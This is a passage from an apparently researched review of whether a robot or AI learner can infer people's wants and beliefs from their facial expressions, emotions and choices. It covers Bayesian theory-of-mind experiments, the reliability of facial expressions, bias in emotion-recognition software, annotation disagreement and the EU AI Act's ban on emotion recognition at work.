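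Grace only watched events in these experiments, whereas the robot's owner usually reacts to something she asked for. In Experiments 3 and 4, Grace acts. While visiting a chemical factory, she finds an unlabelled container of white powder and puts some in John's coffee. Depending on the scenario, she wants him to live or die, and she believes the powder is sugar or poison. Participants in Experiment 3 saw only her reaction to the outcome, while those in Experiment 4 also saw her face before the outcome.

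Her action makes sense if she wants John dead and thinks the powder is poison, or if she wants him to live and thinks it is sugar. In these cases, participants worked out both her want and her belief from a single face. In the other cases, she acts against her wishes, perhaps because someone is forcing her. Participants in Experiment 3 still recognised what she wanted, but they assumed she held whichever belief made her action sensible. For example, when she wanted John to live, thought she was poisoning him and looked happily surprised that he survived, they decided she had thought the powder was sugar. Seeing her face beforehand helped only a little. In Experiment 4, participants rated the right combination of want and belief highest in just one of the four cases in which she acted against her wishes.

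The same calculation reproduces this pattern. Suppose Grace adds the powder with probability 0.8 if she thinks it will get her what she wants, and 0.2 if she thinks it won't. John survives in every row of the table.

| What the observer sees | Probability that Grace wanted John to live | Probability that she thought he was in danger |
|---|---|---|
| She smiles at the news | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| She frowns while waiting, then smiles | 0.80 | 0.68 |
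| She adds the powder, then smiles | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| She adds the powder, frowns while waiting, then smiles | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Her smile suggests that she wanted John to live, so adding the powder suggests that she thought it was harmless. Her frown suggests that she was afraid for him. With these numbers, the two clues cancel exactly.

Wu and colleagues mention coercion, addiction and compulsion as real situations where people act against their own wishes, and anger probably belongs on the list. Suppose the owner snaps at the robot to do the quick job and looks upset when a glass breaks. An onlooker would conclude, correctly, that she cares about the glass, and would also conclude that she hadn't realised it was at risk. But she may have known about the risk and been too angry at the time to care.

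### How much the face contributes

Wu and colleagues also compared participants' inferences with those of a Bayesian model. Separate groups of people rated how plausible each combination of want and belief was, and how likely each action and expression would be given that combination. The model multiplied these ratings to predict what a new group would infer. Its predictions correlated with the new group's answers at 0.95 or higher in every experiment that used photographs, and at 0.91 when six-second film clips of an actor replaced the photographs in the coffee story.

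Without the expressions, the correlations fell to between 0.09 and 0.15 for the plane crash, and to 0.53 and 0.38 for the two coffee experiments. Without the action, they were still 0.84 and 0.89 for the coffee experiments. The expressions mattered more partly because Grace always did the same thing, so her action didn't help distinguish one case from another. A robot that sees its owner choose between many jobs would learn more from those choices than these participants could learn from Grace's action.

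Reaction mapping instead learns a direct link from recorded reactions to what people want, without modelling their beliefs. Wu and colleagues tested a similar approach, using a regression to predict participants' judgements from the action, the outcome and the emotions visible in the face. They trained it on 33 cases at a time and tested it on the other 11. Its median correlation with the judgements was 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the Bayesian model. But 33 cases are very few for training, and the Bayesian model had the advantage of people's own ratings of how likely each reaction was.

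The high correlations mean that people's inferences fit their own expectations about how others react, but those expectations could still be wrong. The correlations also describe averages, and *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* reports that how people combine a face with its context varies between individuals and between kinds of emotion.

Children learn to infer wants from faces before they can infer beliefs. Wu and colleagues describe research in which 18-month-olds could tell from an adult's expressions that she liked a food they disliked, while 14-month-olds could not. In *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events*, Wu and Schulz (2017) tested 122 children with an average age of five. When a character's expression stayed happy or unhappy from before the outcome to after it, the children worked out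 what she wanted but not consistently what she had believed. In *Children's ability to infer beliefs and desires from emotional reactions*, children nearly a year older inferred both from whether the expression changed. Like the adults in Experiment 1, they didn't treat surprise as a sign of a false belief.

### From one choice to twenty emotions

Knowing that someone is unhappy about an outcome isn't enough for a learner to infer what she minds about it, but knowing her more specific emotions might be. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, studied which emotions people expect from players of "Split or Steal", a game on the British television show *Golden Balls*.

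Two players each secretly choose to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything. If both steal, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would always steal, but real contestants split about half the time.

Houlihan and colleagues built a model with three modules. The first infers what a player wants and believes from her choice. It assumes that she values an outcome at

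U = ω₁ · v(money won − money expected) − ω₂ · v(amount ahead) − ω₃ · v(amount behind)

where "ahead" and "behind" compare her winnings with the other player's, the weights ω say how much she cares about each term, and v is a function that makes each extra dollar count for less. She averages this value over what the other player might do and then chooses by the Boltzmann formula. Three more weights cover her reputation, meaning how much she cares what the audience will conclude about her first three weights. The module uses Bayes' rule to work back from her choice to the weights and to her belief about the other player. If she splits, for example, she probably cares less about money and more about not taking an unfair share.

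The second module computes her appraisals once both choices are known. It works out how good the outcome is by her own standards, how it compares with what she expected, and how things would have turned out if she or the other player had chosen differently. The third module converts the appraisals into predicted strengths for 20 emotions, including joy, guilt, envy and relief. It learned these conversions from 554 observers' predictions of players' emotions.

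They then tested the model on another 1,512 observers, who predicted the emotions of 20 invented players, each with a photograph and a short description such as "Software engineer at Google". For comparison, they removed parts of the model. One version ignored what the player's choice reveals about her, and another assumed that players care only about money. The table shows how closely each version agreed with the observers, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

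| Version of the model | Agreement on emotions overall | Agreement on how each player differs from a generic one |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Ignores what the choice reveals | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Money only | 0.66 | 0.12 |

The last column matters more for reward learning. A learner can predict the average player's feelings fairly well without knowing much about what she wants, because nearly everyone is pleased to win and upset to be robbed. Predicting how one player's feelings will differ from another's requires a model of what each of them wants. The robot would have to reason in the opposite direction, inferring its owner's particular wants from her reactions. The full model's score of 0.44 is modest, partly because the observers often disagreed about how the players would differ. The model also received observers' ratings of what each player cared about, so it didn't have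 to infer this from the photographs.

The observers' predictions also suggest which emotions carry the most information about what players want. They expected a player who split and won half the pot to feel about as much joy as one who stole and took all of it, but they expected the player who stole to feel more guilt. A camera that detected only happiness could not distinguish the two players, but detecting guilt would provide evidence that the player who stole cares about fairness.

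Anger and regret differ in a similar way. van Doorn, van Kleef and van der Pligt (2015), in *Deriving meaning from others' emotions*, asked 179 people to imagine a friend describing a car accident. On a seven-point scale, participants rated another person's part in causing the friend's emotion at 5.3 if the friend was angry, 3.4 if the friend was regretful and 4.1 if the story mentioned no emotion. They rated the friend's own part higher if the friend was regretful than if the friend was angry. If a glass breaks and the robot's owner looks angry, she probably blames the robot. If she looks regretful, she probably blames her own request for the quick job, which suggests that she wouldn't stand by it.

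Observers attributed all of these emotions to other people, and no contestant reported what she felt. Houlihan and colleagues say that they modelled people's intuitive theory of emotion and didn't test whether it is accurate. If observers overestimate how guilty thieves feel, the model will too, and a robot that used the model would take a thief's lack of guilt as stronger evidence of greed than it is.

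### When a person gains from being misread

Grace has no reason to hide her feelings from the people judging her, but players of a game often have reason to hide theirs. In *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues had 40 people play 25 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with an animated character called Ethan. In each round, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each can gain by defecting. Ethan defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous choice.

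Only his expressions differed between participants. For some, he showed joy when both players cooperated and regret when he exploited the participant. For others, he did the reverse. People cooperated in 45 per cent of rounds with the cooperative-looking Ethan and 24 per cent with the competitive-looking one. The effect of his smile therefore depended on what he was smiling at. The study was small, but it is consistent with the idea that people respond to what an expression implies about someone's goals and not to the expression alone.

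A follow-up compared Ethan's expressions with written statements, such as "I like this outcome" in place of a joyful expression. The statements changed what people expected him to do next in the same way as the faces did. In three further experiments, people's beliefs about how Ethan had appraised the outcome helped explain why his expressions changed what they expected of him.

But Ethan had no feelings, and both versions of him followed the same strategy. Participants still read different intentions into them, so anyone who can control their face could exploit this tendency. De Melo and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people conceded more to angry negotiators because they took the anger to mean high demands. A negotiator who knew this could pretend to be angry to win concessions.

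An owner who lives alone has little reason to deceive a robot that is trying to help her. But if she shares the robot with a flatmate, each of them might scowl at the other's preferred way of doing things to get the robot to do more things their own way. The robot should then treat a scowl partly as a choice made to get something, and apply a choice model to it as well as an appraisal model.

Politeness also makes some expressions less informative. In the earlier example, the owner smiled at the result 60 per cent of the time if she got what she wanted and 30 per cent of the time if she didn't, so a smile doubled the odds that she had got what she wanted. Suppose that half the time she smiles out of politeness, whatever she feels. The rates become 80 and 65 per cent, and a smile raises the odds by only about a quarter. A blank face is as informative as before, because politeness never produces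 one. Similarly, if a flatmate exaggerates displeasure, the robot should give their scowls less weight but can still trust their smiles.

People's decisions may also matter more than their expressions. *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotions* used the same patterns of expression and asked players how they felt after each round. The partner's expressions strongly affected the players' feelings, while the partner's earlier decisions strongly affected the players' choices. A learner can use both kinds of evidence, and *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* proposes a way to combine them in the same game to explain how people infer how much a partner values others' gains.

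### Language models as a source of appraisals

Houlihan and colleagues built their model for one game, but the robot would need one that works in any kitchen. A language model might be general enough. In *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on 1,280 questions based on 20 short stories, and asked 567 people the same questions.

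In one story, Amy wants to go either to a local state college or to a private college, and believes either that she can influence the decision or that it is mostly random. One college accepts her and the other rejects her, and she feels joyful, grateful, frustrated or disappointed. Each question leaves out one of these facts and asks for it. For example, a question might be which college Amy wanted, given that the state college accepted her and she was joyful.

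Gandhi and colleagues scored each person by how often their answer matched the majority answer of the other participants, and each language model by how often its answer matched the majority answer of all participants. On questions about what the character wanted, people matched the majority 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4 matched it 89 per cent of the time, Claude 88 per cent and Gemini 80 per cent. Without that instruction, the models scored between 69 and 74 per cent.

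The models did worse on some other questions. When asked whether the character had considered an outcome safe, Claude agreed with the majority 61 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for people. Including a picture of the character's face in some questions lowered Claude's score from 87 to 73 per cent for inferring one set of outcomes.

All three models have since been replaced by their developers. Since step-by-step reasoning helped, newer models that reason before answering may well do better on the same questions. But the questions about wants were easy because each gave the emotion, the two possible wants and an outcome that satisfied one of them. In a kitchen, the robot would have to recognise the emotion, work out what had caused it and think of the possible wants for itself.

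The study also shows a problem with programming a robot directly from appraisal theory. Gandhi and colleagues had used the theory to decide which emotion each character should feel. In the stories about safe and expected outcomes, these labels matched the majority's answer only 41 per cent of the time, while individual participants matched it 69 per cent of the time. A language model could be a better guide to how people think others would feel. But it would still describe what most people expect of a typical person, so a robot that relies on it may misread its owner if she is relieved when an ugly vase from her brother breaks.

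### Testing the inference on real wants

None of these experiments compared an observer's inference with what a real person wanted. Wu and colleagues chose whether Grace wanted John to live or die, then gave her a matching facial expression, on the assumption that people look happy when they get what they want. An observer who shares this assumption will do well in their experiments even if real faces often violate it, and a later section covers how often they do. Amy's joy was conveyed only by a written word.

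Such a test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could ask volunteers to rank ten snacks in private, give each volunteer one of the snacks at random and film their faces as they received it. Observers would then guess where the volunteer had ranked the snack. Hunger and mood could affect the ranking, so the researchers should collect it more than once.

Some observers should see the film and others should only hear which snack the volunteer got. Most people probably like chocolate more than plain crackers, so guesses based on the snack alone could be quite accurate, and seeing the face is useful only if it makes the guesses more accurate. For reward learning, both groups should also know what the volunteer chose on earlier days, since a robot would have its owner's past choices to learn from.

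## Whether expressions and emotion labels show what people feel

The earlier examples assumed that the robot's owner smiles 70 per cent of the time when she is pleased and 20 per cent of the time when she isn't. A real robot would have to learn such rates, or rely on a program that turns video of her face into an emotion label. Suppose the program labels her "angry" while the robot is stacking the dishwasher. People who saw the video might choose a different label. She might also not be angry, or be angry about something other than the dishes.

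Developers usually train and test these programs on recordings that other people have labelled, so a published accuracy figure normally measures agreement with those people. To learn what the owner wants, the robot needs to identify what she feels and what the feeling is about.

Observers can agree about what a person feels and still misjudge it. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes an airport study in which researchers asked 110 passengers who had just reported lost luggage to rate their own emotional state, and asked the agents who had served them to rate it too. Judges then rated video clips of 40 of the passengers. Some passengers showed the kind of smile that psychologists have called "felt" because they took it as a sign of real enjoyment. Both agents and judges thought these passengers were in good humour,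 but the smiles were only weakly related to the passengers' own ratings. A program trained on the judges' ratings would match people's judgments very well, but an airline would learn little from it about how its customers felt.

### What raters agree about

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence for the "common view" of emotional expressions. On this view, people scowl when angry, smile when happy and gasp when afraid, reliably and specifically enough for an observer to identify the emotion. "Reliably" means that angry people usually scowl, and "specifically" means that people who aren't angry usually don't. The review covers anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

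Raters agree most when experimenters give them a short list of words to choose from. Someone who sees a scowling face and has to pick one of the six emotions can't answer that the person is confused or in pain. In experiments that offered other options, people described scowling faces as determined or puzzled, and gasping faces as pained, after hearing stories about those states. Barrett and colleagues say the list itself may also encourage people to see anger in a scowl.

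Agreement falls when people label faces in their own words. The Hadza, a people in Tanzania who live partly by hunting and gathering, called smiling faces happy 44 per cent of the time and scowling faces angry 65 per cent of the time. But they often used "anger" for frowning, gasping and nose-wrinkling faces too. Barrett and colleagues suggest that much of the agreement in such studies is about valence, or whether a face looks pleasant or unpleasant. Happiness is often the only pleasant emotion included, so raters can identify it just by seeing that a face looks pleasant.

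The faces in these studies also tend to be posed, and posed faces are more stereotyped than real ones. Barrett and colleagues compared the poses from two studies with a summary of how people move their faces in emotional situations. The poses fitted the common view much better, perhaps because they show what people believe about expressions. The pattern is weaker when professional actors do the posing. *Professional actors demonstrate variability* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found that they portrayed only three emotions with moderate reliability and specificity: fear, happiness and surprise. Observers' labels also changed when they read the scenario along with the photograph.

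### How often a face matches a feeling

Barrett and colleagues draw on a summary of 76 studies, with 4,487 participants, of how people moved their faces during emotional events. People made the expected face 22 per cent of the time on average, and between 11 and 35 per cent of the time for individual emotions. The correlation between the strength of the expression and that of the emotion averaged 0.31.

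The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report* gives Lisa Feldman Barrett's estimate that people scowl about 25 per cent of the time when they are angry. In a later Scientific American article, she puts the figure at about 35 per cent for people in urban cultures, counting partial scowls. The figures depend heavily on what counts as a scowl. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 across the six emotions when counting only full expressions, and 0.23 when including partial ones. The correlation between the strength of the emotion and the strength of the expression was 0.30. They conclude that the six emotions do not reliably come with their predicted expressions.

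A published comment, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures. It points out that the link between emotions and the predicted facial signals is up to one and a half times as strong as the average effect in social psychology, and stronger than 76 per cent of the pooled effects in earlier reviews of research on personality and social behaviour.

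Both descriptions of the data are accurate, but a correlation of 0.30 is weak for a robot that has to act on one person's face, even though an effect that size can count as large in psychology. If the strength of scowling and the strength of anger both follow bell curves, someone who scowls more than average is angrier than average about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

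What the robot can infer from a scowl also depends on how often its owner scowls when she isn't angry. Suppose she is angry one evening in ten and scowls on 35 per cent of those evenings. If she scowls on 10 per cent of her other evenings, a scowl raises the probability that she is angry from 10 to 28 per cent. If she also scowls when she concentrates on a book, and so scowls on 30 per cent of her other evenings, the probability rises to only about 11 per cent. Barrett and colleagues found that most studies don't report how often people make an expression without feeling the matching emotion, so for most expressions nobody knows which case is more realistic.

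Better cameras and software would not change this. Barrett and colleagues report that programs identified individual muscle movements with over 90 per cent accuracy in good laboratory conditions, and below 83 per cent in a 2017 contest using everyday images. Newer programs may well do better. But even perfect detection of a scowl would not show what the person feels, because they might only be reading.

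Researchers also have no perfect measure of what someone feels. They usually ask, but people can be unaware of an emotion or have trouble putting it into words, a condition called alexithymia. Some of the apparent mismatch between faces and feelings could therefore come from poor self-reports. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge these doubts and argue that every available measure of emotion depends on the judgement of the participant, the scientist or an observer.

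### The case for richer categories

Some researchers think the six categories are the problem. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, the psychologists Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression. They argue that people also signal emotion through the voice, gaze, touch and movements of the head and body, and that how an expression unfolds over time matters. A study that matches a still photograph to one of six words would miss most of this.

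Alan Cowen, Keltner and others tested a richer set of categories in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*. They recorded 45,231 reactions by people in North America, Europe and Japan to 2,185 evocative videos. Participants reported at least 21 distinct kinds of emotional experience, and their facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of these experiences. The movements largely had the same meaning across cultures, although many expressions were subtler in Japan.

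These results are good evidence that faces carry more information about feelings than six categories can capture. But the accurate predictions were of the average experience each video produced, based on many viewers' reactions. Individual expressions varied a great deal, which the study attributes partly to differences in what people felt.

Averaging can turn a weak signal into a strong one. The study collected about 21 reactions per video. Suppose each viewer's face has a correlation of only 0.3 with the feeling that a video typically produces, and that everything else about the faces varies independently. The average of 21 faces would then have a correlation of about 0.8 with the typical feeling. A film studio could use this to find out which scenes audiences enjoy. The robot has only one owner, so it would have to average her reactions over many evenings. That would remove some accidental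 variation, but not the effect of a habit such as scowling when she reads.

Context may help more. If a robot has just broken a glass, for example, that is probably why its owner is scowling. *Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research* describes the link between faces and feelings as moderate at best, but suggests that spontaneous reactions to products could be more informative than reactions to the abstract situations used in laboratories.

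Richer categories also don't solve the problem for some of the emotions most useful to a learner, such as regret about a request. According to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, regret, envy and jealousy appear to have no unique facial expression, and observers may need context to recognise them.

### Smiling when frustrated

Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012), in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, showed that a learner could go badly wrong by treating a smile as approval. When they asked people to act out frustration, in 90 per cent of cases the actors didn't smile. But when they actually frustrated people, with a long online form that kept losing their answers, people smiled in 90 per cent of cases, even though they reported significant frustration.

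Observers who watched clips of the frustrated smiles did worse than chance at identifying them. A program that tracked how each smile developed over time told frustrated smiles from delighted ones with 92 per cent accuracy. Delighted smiles tended to build gradually, while frustrated ones appeared and faded quickly. A still photograph doesn't show this difference. A program trained on posed faces would have learned that frustrated people don't smile.

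The program had an easier task than a household robot would, because it only had to choose between two feelings, in situations that the experimenters had designed to produce them. In a kitchen, an owner might smile briefly out of frustration or because they remembered a joke. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) lists satisfaction, encouragement, amusement and frustration among the possible meanings of a smile.

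In the earlier example, the owner smiled at the result 60 per cent of the time if she got what she wanted and 30 per cent if she didn't, so a smile raised the robot's probability that she values speed from 0.66 to 0.80. If she instead smiles 90 per cent of the time when she doesn't get what she wants, as people did with the broken form, a smile should lower the probability from 0.66 to 0.56. A robot that still used the original rates would wrongly raise the probability every time she smiled.

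People learn to hide disappointment early. Barrett and colleagues describe experiments in which preschool children received a beautifully wrapped present that turned out to be something like broken sunglasses. The children smiled at the adult who gave it to them and said thank you, but they often kept their eyes down and slumped their shoulders. A robot that watched only their mouths would conclude that they liked the present, while one that also used posture and words would have a better chance of detecting their disappointment.

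### What the feeling is about

Even a correct label can mislead the robot if the feeling has nothing to do with what the robot did. Cui and colleagues explain that people may react some time after an event or in anticipation of it, so the robot can't simply match each expression with its latest action. People may also be reacting to someone else in the room, a telephone or a television.

Expressions can depend more on the audience than on the event. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other smiled in the way psychologists have linked with real happiness. All eight in the first study were interacting with someone when they smiled. Interaction with an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' own reports of how happy they were. The owner might smile more at her robot's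 work when a friend is in the kitchen.

Scherer and colleagues favour a theory that might help a learner work out the cause. It holds that each step of a person's appraisal of an event produces its own facial movements, rather than the whole face displaying a finished emotion such as anger. A sudden event raises the eyebrows, and one that obstructs a goal lowers the brows and tightens the lips. If this is right, a robot could look for signs that its owner finds an event obstructive, which is closer to what it needs to know than whether she is angry.

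Scherer and colleagues tested the theory by having 20 professional actors perform 13 emotions. The actors used many of the predicted movements, and observers relied on similar movements to infer the emotions. This shows that actors and observers share expectations about how a face should move, but not that the owner's brows come down whenever the robot gets in her way. Scherer and colleagues also warn that the predictions are only approximate because facial muscles serve many purposes.

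### Whose faces get misread

Errors that fall mainly on certain people would make a robot consistently misunderstand them, while errors spread evenly across people would only slow its learning.

Some of the differences are cultural. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see a threat or anger in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western psychologists associate with fear. In the 1960s, the psychologist Paul Ekman photographed the Fore people of Papua New Guinea and assigned emotions to their faces, partly from what he knew of each situation. When other researchers later showed the photographs to Trobriand Islanders, the islanders labeled them differently. Members of some societies, including the Hadza, are more inclined to think that people can't know what is in others' minds, and may describe a face by what the person is doing, such as looking at something.

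Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured how people in small, remote societies move their faces when they feel an emotion. They found one study of posed expressions, in which American students watched videos of nine Fore people acting out emotional stories and picked from six emotions. The students recognised happiness 73 per cent of the time, anger 51 per cent and fear 18 per cent, when guessing would have given 17 per cent. But a robot sold worldwide would encounter unposed expressions, and for many of its owners there is no evidence about what those expressions mean.

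Emotion-recognition programs can also rate similar faces differently by race. Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial programs. One rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled to the same degree. The other rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. If a robot used such a program and discounted requests that seemed angry, it would discount a Black owner's requests more often than a white owner's and take longer to learn what the Black owner wanted.

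Disability and neurodivergence can change how feelings show on the face. Parkinson's disease often reduces facial movement, so someone who is delighted may look blank. In *Can Neurotypical Individuals Read Autistic Facial Expressions?*, Brewer and colleagues (2016) found that observers recognised emotions less well when autistic people posed them, and that autistic observers had the same difficulty. This suggests that the expressions differed from one autistic person to another, so a robot couldn't correct for them by learning a single "autistic" set. Barrett and colleagues found at most weak evidence that people blind from birth make the expected facial expressions.

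Age may also affect how closely expressions match feelings. *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults* reports a weak match between what older adults feel and what their faces show. Earlier studies have produced conflicting results on whether older people's expressions differ from younger people's. Older people are among the most likely users of household robots, so a developer would need to test the robot with them to find out how well it can judge their feelings from their expressions.

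### A detector that is right 80 per cent of the time

Suppose a developer has solved these problems well enough to build a detector that correctly classifies 80 per cent of frustrated people and 80 per cent of everyone else. If 100 of 1,000 people are frustrated, the detector correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 180 of the other 900. Only 80 of its 260 alarms, or 31 per cent, are correct.

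Most alarms are false because people who are not frustrated outnumber those who are by nine to one. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, since a program that never raised an alarm would be right about 90 per cent of people and still be useless. The detector is informative, because an alarm triples the probability that someone is frustrated. But if half of the people who are truly frustrated are frustrated about something other than the robot, only about 15 per cent of alarms reflect a reaction to the robot's behaviour.

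Two alarms in a row from the same detector would raise the probability of frustration to 64 per cent if the detector's errors were independent. But a person whose resting face looks frustrated will set it off every time, so a robot that treated the errors as independent would become more confident in its mistake with each alarm.

The robot can use an alarm without deciding whether it is right. It can weight what it would infer from a frustrated owner and from a calm one by the probability of each mood, as it did with anger in the earlier choice model. If frustration affects requests as anger did there, the probability that an owner who sets off the alarm and asks for the quick job values speed is 0.79. A robot that mistook the detector's 80 per cent for the probability that she is frustrated would get 0.69, because it would attribute too much of her request to her mood.

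Base rates also change between settings. If half of the people on a complaints line are frustrated, 80 per cent of the same detector's alarms will be right. A developer who tested it there and then installed it in kitchens would find that far fewer of its alarms were right.

### Emotion labels for text

Annotators also disagree about emotions in text, although an owner's typed requests avoid some of the difficulties with faces. *GoEmotions* (Demszky and colleagues, 2020) collected labels for 58,000 Reddit comments, using 27 emotions and a neutral category. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94 per cent of the comments, but three or more agreed for only 31 per cent.

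In 2022, Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, re-examined 1,000 of the comments and judged that 308 had the wrong label. The dataset had labelled one of these, a sarcastic remark about cold McDonald's food, as love. The company had a commercial reason to find fault, but many of its examples are hard to dispute. The original raters saw each comment without the surrounding conversation, so they often had to guess its tone.

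Even if such mistakes were corrected, the labels would still record only what readers think the writer felt. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li et al., 2025) compared writers' own reports of the emotions in their texts with labels from human annotators and large language models. Both sets of labels often differed from the writers' reports, though the language models did better than the human annotators in nearly every comparison. Human annotators did better when they were demographically similar to the writer, while the models improved only slightly when given the writer's demographic details.

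This result matters for reward learning because a developer who trains a language model on annotators' labels may be copying the less accurate source. A score against such labels can also understate how well a model infers writers' emotions, or overstate it if the model has learned the annotators' mistakes. The same caution applies to models that process video and sound. *EmoBench-M* (2025) found that the multimodal models of the time were much worse than people at recognising emotions. Newer models may have closed that gap, but matching human labels would not show that they correctly infer what the person in the video felt.

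### Ways to make labels more useful

When raters disagree about a face, a developer can train a program on the proportion who chose each label, called a label distribution, instead of only the majority label. If six of ten raters call a face angry and four call it puzzled, the program learns those proportions. Barsoum and colleagues (2016) collected ten labels for each image in a standard set of faces and trained programs both ways. The best method that used the proportions reached 85 per cent accuracy, about one percentage point more than training on the majority label. They scored accuracy against the majority label, so the gain was in agreement with the raters. For a robot, the larger benefit may be that a program trained on proportions can report that a face is ambiguous.

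Coarser labels are easier to get right. In *GoEmotions*, a language model scored 0.46 out of 1 on the full set of emotions. It scored 0.64 when the researchers merged the emotions into six broad groups plus neutral, and 0.69 when they used only positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral. Valence also seems easier to infer across cultures. Barrett and colleagues report that people in several small-scale societies could reliably infer valence from faces, but not arousal. However, the robot can't use valence alone to distinguish anger at the robot from regret about the request.

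*Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor*, a review of research on a computer tutor for students, shows that face-reading software matches students' own reports much better for some emotions than for others. The two agreed 75.6 per cent of the time when the researchers grouped similar emotions, such as anger and frustration. Agreement was 84 per cent for happiness but 7 per cent for surprise. A robot could reasonably put some trust in such software when it detects happiness and ignore it when it detects surprise.

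Asking people what they feel gives the learner labels for the feeling itself, since the report comes from the person who had it. The robot can also ask what the feeling is about, although people can be wrong about this too. Constant questions would be annoying, and asking a furious person whether she is furious may make her angrier. The robot could instead ask occasionally and use the replies to calibrate the emotions it infers from its camera.

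Such calibration could deal with the owner who scowls when she reads. Rudovic and colleagues (2018) tested a version of it with 35 autistic children in Japan and Serbia who took part in therapy sessions with a robot. After they adapted a general program to each child, it estimated the child's valence, arousal and engagement better than programs that were not personalised. Its agreement with human experts was about 60 per cent. Because the experts' judgement was the standard, the study shows that personalisation made the program agree better with the experts, but not how well either understood the children. Cui and colleagues also expect mappings trained on a particular person to work better than general ones.

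A program can also stay silent when it is unsure. Suppose the frustration detector raises an alarm only for the clearest cases, catching 40 per cent of frustrated people and wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 people, 100 of them frustrated, it gives 40 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so 69 per cent of its alarms are correct instead of 31 per cent. It misses the other 60 frustrated people, so the robot must treat silence as only weak evidence of calm. The tutoring research suggests that strong feelings are easier to detect, since agreement between measures was more than 10 per cent higher when students rated an emotion at the top of the scale than when they rated it lower.

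None of these studies tested whether better labels led to better estimates of what people want. A learner could avoid labels by learning directly how a person's reactions relate to rewards, as the systems in the next section do. That removes the raters' mistakes, but a polite smile can mislead such a system just as easily.

### The law on reading emotions at work

Doubts about emotion recognition have influenced the law. Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

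Recital 44, which explains the ban, cites serious concerns about the scientific basis of these systems, including limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues identify the same three shortcomings. The recital also cites the power that employers and schools have over the people they would be watching. Better science wouldn't remove that concern, because a perfectly accurate detector would be more useful than a flawed one to an employer who wanted to punish staff for being unhappy.

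The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of moving. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission concluded that this definition covers inferring emotion from how someone types, but not analysing the emotional tone of written text, because the text isn't biometric data. Recital 18 also excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness, and detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

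The exceptions for safety and medical uses are narrow. The Commission's guidelines limit safety reasons to protecting life and health, so preventing theft would not count, and they don't accept general monitoring of stress at work as a medical purpose. The Act also doesn't cover systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Emotion recognition is generally legal outside workplaces and schools, so the Act doesn't ban a robot that reads its owner's face at home. Such systems still fall into the Act's high-risk category, and whoever uses them must inform the people observed.

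The experiments on mood suggested that a developer might want to know when paid annotators are stressed, so that it could give their comparisons less weight. Using a webcam and a program to infer this would probably be illegal in the EU because annotators, unlike the robot's owner, are at work. The guidelines interpret "workplace" broadly enough to include virtual spaces and self-employed people, so hiring freelancers who work from home would be unlikely to avoid the ban.

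Getting the annotators' consent wouldn't help either, because the ban has no exception for it. EU data protection law also requires consent to be freely given, and European regulators consider that unlikely when an employer asks an employee. An annotator who needs the next batch of work may not feel able to refuse to be on camera.

A developer could instead ask annotators to report their own moods, which involves no AI inference from biometric data, or use the length of the shift as a rough guide to tiredness. It could also analyse their written comments, though data protection law would still apply. The law is less clear about a system that learns rewards from annotators' faces without ever producing an emotion label. Its developer could argue that it infers preferences rather than emotions, but Recital 18 lists satisfaction as an emotion, and estimating from someone's face how much they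 like an answer is very close to inferring that they are satisfied with it.

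## Experiments with agents that learn from faces and voices

A designer can make a robot learn from its owner's face in two ways. The first is to have a program label the owner's emotion and look up a reward for that label in a table, where a happy face might count as +3 and an angry one as −3. The second is to train a reaction mapping, which estimates the reward directly from the movements of the owner's face and head.

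The designer fills in the table, so it needs no data about what people want. But it gives an expression the same meaning for everyone, and the evidence on smiles and scowls makes that assumption doubtful. A reaction mapping can learn from its training data that a smile means little, or that people often smile at mistakes. But to train one, the designer needs recordings of people reacting to events whose value to them is already known.

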